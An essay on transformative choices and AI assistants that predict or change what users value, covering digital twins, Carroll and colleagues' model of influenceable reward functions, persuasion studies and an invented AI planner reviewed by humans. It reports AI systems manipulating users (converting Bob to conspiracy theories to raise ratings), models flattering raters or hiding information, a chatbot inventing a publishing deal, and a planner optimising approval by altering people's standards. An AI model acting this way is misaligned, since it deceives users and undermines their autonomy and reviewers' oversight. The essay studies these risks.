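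Groups face a further problem that individuals don't, because a group's decision can change who its members are. For example, a housing co-operative of ten people might be deciding whether to admit ten more. The present members rate growing at 4 and staying small at 6.5. If the co-operative grew, they would come to rate growing at 8, and the newcomers would rate it at 9.

Present ratings only: growing 4, staying small 6.5

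Present members, now and later: growing (4 + 8)/2 = 6, staying small 6.5

Newcomers included, everyone's ratings equal: growing (4 + 8 + 9)/3 = 7, staying small 6.5

Growing is the better choice only if the co-operative counts people who will join because of the decision. A country considering its immigration policy must also decide whether to count such people, as must anyone reviewing an AI's plan for people who don't exist yet.

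A trial would help only if the group could learn from it without changing too much. Sebo and Paul give the example of someone who takes a summer internship in finance to find out whether the career would corrupt her. An internship immersive enough to tell her much may already be changing her preferences. Stockholm could learn a lot from a seven-month trial of its congestion charge because traffic responded quickly and the city could drop the charge afterwards. A seven-month trial of a new way of raising children would reveal little about the adults those children would become, and a trial long enough to show this would have helped to form the people judging the results.

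## AI assistants that predict or change what users value

Many people already ask AI assistants whether to change career, emigrate or leave a partner. An assistant that knew a user well might be able to tell her how she would rate each life after living it. A good prediction would avoid the need for a trial that changes the people judging it. But an assistant she talks to every day might also change what she wants, and its predictions could then come true because of its influence rather than because it understood her.

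### Predictions built from other people's lives

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can improve most decisions but can't make transformative ones rational. For a diner in an unfamiliar city, an assistant can list nearby restaurants, find out that roughly 3 per cent of people are allergic to shellfish, and help her work out what she feels like eating. A streaming service can predict which films she will like from her viewing history, but a woman deciding whether to have a first child has no such record of herself as a parent.

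Medicine offers a possible way to fill the gap. Doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can't say what they want, and relatives often guess wrong. In a 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people speaking for a patient predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68 per cent of the time. A patient preference predictor would instead estimate those wishes from the choices of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would also use the patient's emails, blog posts and social media. One bioethicist has suggested that this version might help to justify overruling patients who can still decide for themselves, if a decision seriously conflicted with their deeper commitments.

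Villiger asks what such a predictor could tell the childless woman. It might count the baby videos she watches, the photos she takes of her friends' babies and the remarks about children in her diary. But to infer anything from these facts about her life as a parent, it needs a rule such as "people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more". That rule is based on data about other people, so her personal data only place her in a narrower reference class.

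The predictor could instead draw the rule from her own life. Suppose that whenever she wrote more warmly about one option than the others, she valued it more once she had it. The predictor could extend this pattern to parenthood. But the pattern comes from holidays and jobs, and Villiger sees no reason why warm writing should predict the value of something she can't yet grasp.

He concludes that there is a dilemma, because the prediction rests either on how similar people came to value parenthood or on how she values other things, and neither is how she herself values being a parent. He also asks how she should decide if the two sources disagree.

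This seems to confuse the source of the evidence with its subject. As Pettigrew said of testimony, the experiences of parents who resemble the woman are evidence about *her* values, so a forecast based on them could be good.

There is also a standard statistical method for combining sources that disagree. Suppose parents like her rate parenthood at 8, while her own writing suggests 4. The method weights each forecast in proportion to one over its squared typical error. If forecasts from similar people usually miss by 2 points, forecasts from personal writing usually miss by 4, and the errors are unrelated, the parents' ratings get a weight of 0.8 and her writing gets 0.2.

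Combined forecast: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2

The hard part is learning how much each kind of forecast usually differs from people's later ratings. Researchers would need to record a large group of people's forecasts before those people became parents, and collect their ratings afterwards.

### Whether accuracy is enough

One could reply to Villiger that a prediction's source doesn't matter as long as the prediction is accurate. Digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as a particular person would, have shown mixed accuracy in tests.

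For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to a long social survey 85 per cent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got much weaker results in 2025, when they compared people with their twins across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

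Both teams tested twins on people as they already were. A fair test for transformative choices would make a twin of a childless person and check its forecast after that person had been a parent for several years. The results so far give some reason to trust a twin on questions close to those used to build it, but none of those questions were close to parenthood.

Villiger assumes for the sake of argument that the predicted value is accurate. Even then, he says, it is unclear whether the woman as she is now or the parent she would become will enjoy that value. She could learn from a further prediction how her values would shift, but she might still feel that this parent was a stranger.

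A twin might help with that as well. In a scenario Villiger considers, developers create the woman's digital twin, put it through simulated parenthood and alter its values to match. She then chats with her "digital twin plus parenthood" and gets used to the person she might become. Villiger points out that nobody can yet build an accurate version, partly because the kind of parent she becomes will depend on the particular child she has. He also doubts that chatting with the twin would help more than talking to an actual parent who used to be like her, since the twin only imitates someone who has been through the experience.

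He is probably right about a single conversation. But a collection of digital twins might show her, as a real parent can't, how differently her life might go with an easy baby, a sick baby or two babies at once. That would be useful if the range of outcomes was realistic. However, an hour with a warm, contented version of herself could also make her want a child more, and the designers would have decided how contented that version sounded.

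His last point is that AI can't determine how much weight to give present and future preferences, because that is a normative question. He infers that even perfect predictions would leave the rational choice undetermined. That is true only when the choice depends on the weights. Suppose a man rates staying in his country at 5 and would still rate it at 5 later. If he moved, he would come to rate life abroad at 8, and once he hears this forecast, he rates the prospect at 6. Moving is then better whatever weights he uses, so an accurate forecast is enough to determine the rational choice.

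If he dislikes the person he would become and rates the prospect at 3, he faces the same problem as Aneri. The answer depends on how much weight his present self gets, which a forecast cannot determine. So Villiger's conclusion holds for some transformative choices, probably including many of the hardest, but not for all.

### Ordinary risk and deeper uncertainty

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) worries that AI systems make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. A model with good data can estimate a student's chance of getting into a nursing course, finishing it and finding work, which are ordinary unknowns. She may also wonder whether she will be glad to have become a nurse, which depends partly on how nursing changes her. If an assistant combines everything into a "92 per cent match", even an accurate score can mislead her, because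 she can't see which part of her uncertainty it has reduced.

Ji borrows Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting to describe an illusion in which a user seems to be opting when she is really drifting or converting. For example, she accepts the top suggestion, applies, enrols and moves house. Each step feels voluntary, but she never faces the decision as a whole.

One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months a chatbot praised his work, then invented a publishing deal with a 100,000-yuan advance and gave him a real address where he should meet an agent. When nobody came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. This case mostly shows the harm of fabrication. Ji's other example fits the argument better. A student chooses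 computer science because AI has made it look valuable, while AI is also automating the junior jobs she hopes to get.

Ji proposes three requirements for AI systems that advise on such decisions:

- **Existential honesty:** the system should state what it can't predict and which idea of success its advice assumes.
- **Ecological rationality:** the advice should fit the user's circumstances. A bad recommendation does more damage to someone with no savings and nobody else to ask.
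- **Counterfactual reparation:** companies and institutions should keep records of why a system recommended a path, and help people return to the options they gave up if it goes wrong.

Existential honesty would take little effort, at least in its simplest form. The nursing student's assistant could report her chance of finishing the course, say how many nurses with similar backgrounds were glad of their choice, and add that her values may change. Reparation is much harder, because someone must work out what she would have done without the advice. Ji also relies on argument and a few cases, and does not measure whether people who use AI become worse at making big decisions. Some may become better, for example because an assistant suggests a career nobody they know has tried.

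### When the assistant can change the ratings

A system that predicts what people like can also change what they like, without anyone planning it. Villiger cites the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a recommendation system can become more accurate either by learning a viewer's tastes or by changing them to fit its predictions. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so a service that keeps suggesting crime dramas may lead a viewer to love them, and its predictions will then look very accurate.

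In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem of AI assistants that change what users value. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow. The problem gets worse if the assistant learned in training that it can satisfy Alice more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her eat well.

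Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over some number of steps, called its horizon. A fixed reward function says how much each step is worth. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, and allow the system's own actions to change it. Their version has five parts:

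- **States** (*S*) describe the outside world.
- **Cognitive states** (*Θ*) include everything about the person that affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. A particular cognitive state is *θ*.
- **Actions** (*A*) are what the system can do, usually including doing nothing.
- **A transition function** (*T*) gives the probability of the next state and the next *θ*, given the present ones and the action.
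- **Reward functions** (*R*_θ), one for each *θ*, say how a person in that cognitive state would rate a step.

The transition function can represent influence on the person because it describes how the person changes as well as how the world does. Two reward functions can also assign different values to the same step, even if the person takes that step in a different frame of mind.

In the team's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original state. His ratings for each step are:

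| The system's action | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each of three steps. His original self rates the first conspiracy theory, and his converted self rates the other two.

Do nothing: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

Show conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

So the system does best by converting him, although he would have hated the idea. Over two steps, converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so a system that looked only two steps ahead would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can change in one way and can't change back. If the person's long-run average rating after the change would exceed the best average possible without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always change them.

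One might object that Bob's original rating should be lower than −100 if conversion is really so bad for him. To prevent conversion, it would have to be below −170 over three steps and below −8,900 over 100 steps. The team replies that the converted Bob could raise his ratings in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. This is the same scale problem as in Aneri's career choice, but it is worse here because each self has a motive to exaggerate.

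A short horizon isn't always safer either. Clickbait gets attention at once but makes readers trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Eight ways to count the ratings

Any system of this kind needs a rule about whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and test them on Bob and several other people, including Derek, adapted from an example of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

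| Rule | Ratings that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's ratings at the time of each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The ratings the person ends up with, applied to every step | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | The ratings the person started with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The ratings the person would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
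| Constrained real-time reward | Ratings at the time of each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's present rating of the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set of ratings that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All the ratings the person could come to have; none may prefer inaction to the plan | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

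Some of these rules resemble existing methods. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because people click according to their tastes at the time. Chatbot developers commonly train models on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. A model trained this way can score well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

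Final reward is the most permissive rule. It would convert Bob even with a single step left, since his converted self would rate that step at 100 and his original self would rate doing nothing at 10. It relies entirely on later approval, as Stevie's parents did.

Initial reward can trap people in the values they started with, although it seems like the obvious remedy. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his ratings, the system would keep him one, and it would convert him back if he changed his mind. Initial reward also makes Derek miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

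Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, but only by ruling out most kinds of influence. Constrained real-time reward would stop a tutor from awakening an interest in physics that a student wouldn't have developed otherwise. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence only if every reachable version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. If several plans qualify, the system has to pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. When versions disagree as strongly as Bob's, doing nothing is the only plan that qualifies.

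The team concludes that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. The examples are tiny and use numbers the team chose, so they show that each rule can go wrong, but not how often it would. The result is stronger because the examples assume that the system knows everyone's ratings, which a real system would have to estimate.

The most troubling example is probably Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her on the sofa. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Bob's ratings are the same, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled if the system converted Bob. No rule based only on the ratings, whether one of the eight objectives or a weighted sum over selves,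 can favour nudging Diana without also favouring converting Bob.

So a system needs information that the numbers don't include. Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted to be pushed to exercise, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention that people could rate changes in their own preferences directly, though their model doesn't allow this. Such ratings would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but they wouldn't settle Alice's, because she first asked the assistant to resist her later wishes and then withdrew the request.

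*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers stop trying to match a user's preferences and instead build assistants that meet the standards of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in those standards would help negotiate them. This approach explains why Bob and Diana seem so different, since people expect a trainer to push a little but don't expect a news feed to convert them. It also fits ordinary life, where people need no formula to help friends whose wishes change. The proposal is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which may act as trainer, tutor, news source and companion in the same afternoon, because these roles permit different amounts of influence.

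### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limits on how much. They compare the user's preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor. The gap at time *t* is the distance between her expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. They set a total budget, *B*, and a cap, *δ*:

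Sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ *B*

Gap at every time *t* ≤ *δ*

Suppose a user's liking for long articles would stay at 6 out of 10 without a video app. Over ten weeks, a slow app lowers it by half a point a week for four weeks, then holds it at 4. A fast app lowers it to 4.5 in the first week and holds it there. The budget is 16 and the cap is 2.

Slow app: 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 7 × 2 = 17

Fast app: 10 × 1.5 = 15

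The slow app breaks the budget, while the fast one passes both tests. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any one time. A speed limit would compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

Using expected preferences causes another problem. If a chatbot were equally likely to move a political moderate from 5 to either 0 or 10, her expected position would still be 5 and the gap would be zero, even though she was certain to end up at an extreme. Measuring the gap separately for each way her life might go would avoid this. Both problems can be fixed, and limits like these still seem more useful than a ban on all influence.

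The choice of baseline matters more than the formula. If the company compared the slow app with a rival that also lowers people's liking for articles to 4 at the same pace, the gap would be zero every week. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on culture and the user's stage of life, and they acknowledge that "no intervention" is a poor standard for someone with an addiction. They leave the baseline as an open modelling decision and don't say who should make it.

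By default, the company that builds an assistant would decide how it may influence users' values, and the company has an interest in making that influence look small. A regulator would have less of a conflict of interest, but it would then be deciding how citizens' tastes should develop. The user could choose for herself, though this would give her present self authority over her later ones. For adults, a sensible compromise might be to let users choose what the assistant is for and have someone outside the company measure how it affects them.

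Experiments can supply some baselines. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which people randomly assigned to give up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But they still lived among Facebook users, so the experiment couldn't show what they would have been like if nobody had used Facebook.

The pair also propose four other constraints. One requires that people, judging by their final preferences, endorse what happened to them, but this has the same weakness as final reward. Another forbids a system from making the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate, which would count against converting Bob even if he ended up delighted.

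### How much people change anyway

A limit on influence is hard to enforce if people's answers vary even without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 of these choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

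The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, 6 to 20 per cent of a person's answers to a repeated case differed from their usual answer. The rate was lowest when nearly all the considerations favoured one patient, and higher when they conflicted.

These rates limit how accurate any predictor can be. If someone chooses the same patient 80 per cent of the time, a predictor that always names that patient will be wrong one time in five. Keswani and colleagues also trained models on people's answers. When each person had their own model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. The gap was 5 points when a single model learned from everyone. For the least stable group, the models usually got worse over time.

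The rates also make influence harder to measure. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that two answers from the same person differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent. A company that saw a third of its users reverse their answers to a hard question couldn't conclude that its assistant had influenced them. The company would need to compare them with similar people who hadn't used the assistant, and check whether the users' answers had shifted more in one direction.

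Some of the change in the study may have come from learning. The steadier participants came to rely more on whichever consideration mattered most to them, perhaps because they had worked out what they thought, or because they were tired and looking for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

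Sometimes users may have no settled preference to protect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings developers use to train chatbots don't reflect genuine preferences. People often answer questions about things they have never considered just to be cooperative, and they may mean different things by a word such as "helpful". When the team removed the most inconsistent raters from its data, the majority judgement on whether material was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

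That is a problem for any limit measured from a user's starting views. If she had no view about whether to move her parents into a care home, for example, an assistant's first question about it may help create one. How the assistant frames that question matters more than any later nudge, much as the default plan shaped what Mary wanted from her health insurance.

### What remains after the conversation ends

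Conversations with AI can change people's views for weeks or months, at least on specific questions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), testing 19 language models on 707 political issues. When they contacted some participants again a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation remained. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

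Another experiment did the reverse of what happened to Bob. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and a chatbot then argued against that evidence. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later.

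A limit based only on how much people changed might treat these results alike. Carroll and colleagues' model represents changes of belief and changes of taste alike as changes in *θ*. Kanwal and Tran separate beliefs from preferences, so their accuracy constraint could allow an assistant to correct a conspiracy theorist but forbid it to win a political argument with false claims. This approach seems better, though someone has to decide which claims are false, and many questions people ask assistants aren't factual.

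Neither experiment involved anything close to a transformative experience. A participant who changes her mind about a tax still has the same friends and ambitions, and she can go back to the evidence and change her mind again. Someone who discusses her work, marriage and plans with an assistant every day for ten years may change in ways that a one-month follow-up can't detect. By then she may also not clearly remember what she wanted before she started.

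## An AI-designed world put to human reviewers

Someone who has spent ten years talking to an AI assistant can still compare herself with friends who haven't. If an AI planner redesigned a whole society, everyone she knew would have changed too, and reviewers would have to judge the change before anyone had experienced it.

The following case and all its figures are invented. A planner has drawn up three possible futures for a country. As in Drexler's open agency model, the planner only makes proposals, and a panel of human reviewers chooses among them.

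- World X keeps people's values mostly as they are, with better medicine and shorter working hours.
- World Y gives everyone a new sense, which lets them perceive other people's feelings directly.
- World Z edits people's brains so that they are content with anything.

The reviewers rate each world from 0 to 100 by their present values. The planner correctly forecasts how the future inhabitants would rate it. The reviewers can't score Y because they don't know what having the new sense would be like.

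| World | Reviewers | Future inhabitants | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Y | No score | 90 | 45 to 95 |
| Z | 5 | 99 | 52 |

Z scores highest on later approval. X scores highest on present preference, at least of the two worlds the reviewers can score. If the two measures have equal weight, X beats Z comfortably, but the reviewers can't rank Y against X. If *r* is the score they would give Y if they could, Y's total is (*r* + 90)/2. Y beats X if *r* is above 55, and the reviewers don't know whether it is.

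The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. Z scores higher than X when present ratings get less than about 27 per cent of the weight. Suppose 50 million people alive now share the reviewers' ratings, and another 200 million would eventually live under the plan. If everyone counts equally, present ratings get 20 per cent of the weight, and Z scores 80.2 to X's 74.

### No witnesses and no bystanders

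People choosing whether to have a child can ask parents, and Mike May could have read about a handful of people who gained sight late, but nobody has lived in Y. The reviewers could talk to people who are unusually good at reading faces, but that skill probably differs in kind from what people in Y would experience, as sharp hearing differs from bat sonar.

A trial with volunteers would help less than it seems. A volunteer who could sense the feelings of people who couldn't sense hers would have an advantage over them, though she might be lonely. In Y everyone would have the sense, which would change how people lie, flirt, bargain and run for office. Volunteers couldn't learn about those changes from a trial, just as the first person to own a telephone couldn't have learned from it what a world full of telephones would be like.

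Everyone in Y would also change at once. Most changes leave some people unaffected, and those people can tell the others that they have become boring, cruel, or happier. The first adults in Y would remember life without the sense, but their children wouldn't. Within a few generations, nobody could compare the two worlds from memory, and the decision to adopt Y would have shaped the tastes of everyone judging it.

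### When a planner searches for approval

The planner can raise a world's rating by improving the world or by altering the people who rate it. Parents and governments also change the people who later judge them, but they mostly do it clumsily and as a side effect. A planner could compare thousands of alterations and forecast the approval each would produce. It could alter people this way without any wish to manipulate them. The recommendation system in the model by Carroll and colleagues needs no such wish to convert a user who gives higher ratings once converted.

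Suppose a planner examines 1,000 plans, and the average plan would get a rating of 75 from the people living under it. Differences in how well the plans serve people typically move the rating up or down by 2 points, and differences in how they alter people's standards typically move it by 6. If these two influences are independent and follow bell curves, the plan with the highest rating should score about 95. Only about 2 of its 20 extra points would come from serving people better, and the other 18 would come from altered standards.

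If plans could typically move people's standards by only 1 point, the winning plan would get a lower rating, about 82, but would create a better place to live, because about 6 of its 7 extra points would come from serving people better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reviewers could easily discover the problem with Z by asking the planner how Z's inhabitants would rate a plainly worse world. People who are content with anything would also rate X, or even a prison, at 99, so their approval of Z is not evidence that Z is good.

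But a planner could design people who love exactly the arrangements its plan provides and dislike all others. They would object to the prison, and to X. Any test that reviewers apply to the finished judges becomes another criterion for the planner's search to meet. Limiting which changes to people the planner may consider, or asking how it arrived at the changes it proposes, would be safer. Y's 90 would be decent evidence if the planner had chosen the new sense to reduce cruelty and only afterwards worked out how much the inhabitants would approve. It would be much weaker evidence if the planner had tried 10,000 versions of the sense and kept the one whose users were most pleased.

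### Mill's competent judges

If present people know too little and future people may be unreliable, the reviewers might look for better judges. In the chapter "What Utilitarianism Is" of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill described a test for comparing two pleasures. One is more desirable if all or almost all of those who have experienced both clearly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. The judges must be "competently acquainted with both".

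Mill thought such judges would prefer a life that used their higher faculties, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. This seems to count against Z. The first people edited in Z would remember their old lives, so they would have experienced both worlds. But Mill also expects his judges to be capable of appreciating both, and the edit removes their ability to find anything lacking, so they could not tell which world was better.

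Mill's test doesn't help with Y, because it relies on judges who have experienced both options, and no one has experienced Y yet. The reviewers would have to approve Y before they could find out whether approving it was right.

### Imagining a fully informed adviser

Later philosophers replaced Mill's actual judges with hypothetical ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces this idea from Mill to Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton, among others. On a full-information account, what is good for a person depends on what she would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to live each option. Without those facts, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart even though they are badly matched, and someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it and still be missing out.

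Railton adds that the informed self should act as an adviser. Someone who already knows when a film starts doesn't want to look up the time, but she would advise her uninformed self to do so. Railton defines a person's good as what that person "would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full information and no errors of reasoning (quoted in Shemmer, 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*).

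This approach has attracted people who work on AI. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should work out what people would want if their preferences developed in certain ways, such as through learning more, and should act on that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The reviewers' equivalent would be to ask the planner what a fully informed version of each of them would recommend.

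The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good would prefer informed desires to actual ones. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the right time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch *determined* the time, any reading would be right. Sobel replies that information makes a desire fit what the option would really be like. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester would have her clear her palate between flavours and would vary their order, so that she responded to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste. This is a good reason to want informed judges, but it assumes that one person can sample every option.

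### No single viewpoint

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could fully appreciate certain alternative lives and then choose between them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream flavour. A person who tries liquorice ends up with the same tastes as if she had chosen peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop. She would already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate each life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

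Norlin's example closely resembles the choice between X and Y. An adviser who has the new sense might find X muted and lonely, while one who lacks it might find Y intrusive. If an adviser had neither reaction, it is hard to see what she would base her preference on.

David Sobel reached a similar conclusion a year before Rosati, arguing in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable. As Shemmer summarises their shared argument, an adviser comparing two ways of experiencing an event would have to occupy both points of view at once, but some points of view exclude each other.

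The adviser could take turns instead. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* asks whether Sobel's objections also threaten Yudkowsky's proposal, and describes a procedure that Sobel considered:

1. The adviser lives one of the lives from beginning to end.
2. She forgets it completely, so that it can't colour the next one.
3. She repeats this for every other life under comparison.
4. She gets all the memories back and compares them.

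Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. In the reviewers' case, if the adviser regained her memories of X and Y without the new sense, her memories of Y might be like a blind person's fading memories of colour. If she regained them with it, she would be remembering X as an inhabitant of Y. Sobel also thought the process might drive her mad, which seems a fair worry about a human being but has little bearing on a computer model of one.

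Sobel also objects that an adviser who had known something far better might judge an ordinary life hardly worth living, much as people might regard their own lives after severe brain damage. Yudkowsky suggests in a comment on the article that this comes from a familiar bias, in which losses typically feel 2 to 2.5 times as strong as equal gains. If X and Y were worth 70 and 90 to the adviser, going from X to Y would feel like gaining 20 points, and going back would feel like losing 40 to 50. He would have the AI correct for this by rating the outcomes themselves instead of the moves between them. That would work only if the 70 and the 90 were already on the same scale.

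### A parliament of possible selves

A planner could combine several viewpoints instead of looking for one. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* suggests a parliament, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which a computer simulates versions of a person who have developed in different ways. These versions vote on what the person should do and trade votes, so no single version has to understand every life.

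This avoids the amnesia procedure, but the result then depends on which members are chosen. According to the article itself, if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce a parliament of the insane. A commenter adds that each version might vote for whichever life would make the person most like itself. Suppose the planner fills 100 seats by sampling from the futures it has generated, which are 60 variants of Z, 25 of Y and 15 of X. If the members vote for their own kind of world, Z gets a majority only because the planner produced so many variants of it.

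Yudkowsky also questions whether people should defer to a version of themselves just because that version has lived the life in question. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want the strength of that craving to count as a reason to give him any. He would prefer an AI to work out how possible experiences rate by his *present* values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might come to have. This approach protects him from heroin and the reviewers from Z, but it gives no answer for Y, because the reviewers can't yet apply their present values to a sense they can't picture.

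Shemmer proposes another filter on an adviser's recommendations. The adviser should give only advice that the person could in principle reasonably accept, at least in the sense that someone the person reasonably trusts could see the justification for it. Shemmer imagines a man whose fully informed self has converted to a religion and wants him to convert too. The information allowed the conversion but didn't require it. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to convert just because his informed self recommends it.

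The reviewers could apply this standard. "You would be content" doesn't justify Z to anyone who cares about more than contentment. A planner could offer more in support of Y, for example that fewer people would suffer unnoticed. This reason doesn't convey what the sense is like, but a reviewer's doctor or sister could examine it.

Sobel and Rosati may also have asked too much of ideal judges. Norlin says that Rosati doesn't prove that a perfect adviser is impossible, and that defining full information as everything a person is *capable* of knowing would avoid her objection. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the writer Gwern, collects other replies. The philosopher Stephen Campbell would have the judge compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking. A commenter points out that anyone can tell that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day spent being beaten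 up by baboons. Another thinks that two lives may be incomparable if some informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other.

These replies seem right, and they help the reviewers rank X above Z, which doesn't require perfect judgment. They don't help the reviewers rank Y. Judgment can be good enough despite small errors, but the reviewers know almost nothing about what Y would be like.

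### Outcomes the reviewers have no concept of

The reviewers may also be unable to list Y's possible outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that transformative choices in general are best understood this way. The person choosing doesn't know all the possible outcomes, let alone which one will occur.

They call the later discovery of new possibilities awareness growth, and describe two forms. In expansion, a person discovers a possibility she hadn't thought of, as when a new parent discovers a kind of tiredness that still lets people function reasonably well. In refinement, she discovers that something she hadn't considered makes a difference, such as how sociable her child is.

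Steele and Stefánsson, unlike Paul, think people can still choose rationally. A person who expects her awareness to grow can add a catch-all, "something I can't now describe", to her list of possible outcomes and give it a probability and a value. Suppose the reviewers see a 70 per cent chance that Y leads to outcomes they can describe, including fewer quarrels, less privacy and faster-spreading panics, and they rate these outcomes at 65 on average. The catch-all gets the other 30 per cent and has an unknown value *c*.

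Reviewers' score for Y: 0.7 × 65 + 0.3*c* = 45.5 + 0.3*c*

The score must now lie between 45.5 and 75.5 instead of between 0 and 100. With equal weights, Y's total lies between about 68 and 83. Y beats X if *c* is above about 32.

To estimate *c*, Steele and Stefánsson suggest asking how someone exactly like oneself, but more aware, would judge the outcome. If there are several possible answers, the person should average them by how likely each is:

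*v*(outcome) = Σ *P*(*v*ᵢ⁺) × *v*ᵢ⁺(outcome)

Here *v* is the person's present rating, each *v*ᵢ⁺ is a rating she might give once she is more aware, and *P*(*v*ᵢ⁺) is its probability. The formula assumes that only her awareness grows, that she doesn't expect to change her mind about how likely the events are, and that she doesn't care, for its own sake, which ratings she ends up with. If a more aware reviewer is equally likely to rate the catch-all at 60 or at 20, *c* is 40. The reviewers' score for Y is then 57.5, and Y beats X 73.75 to 72.5.

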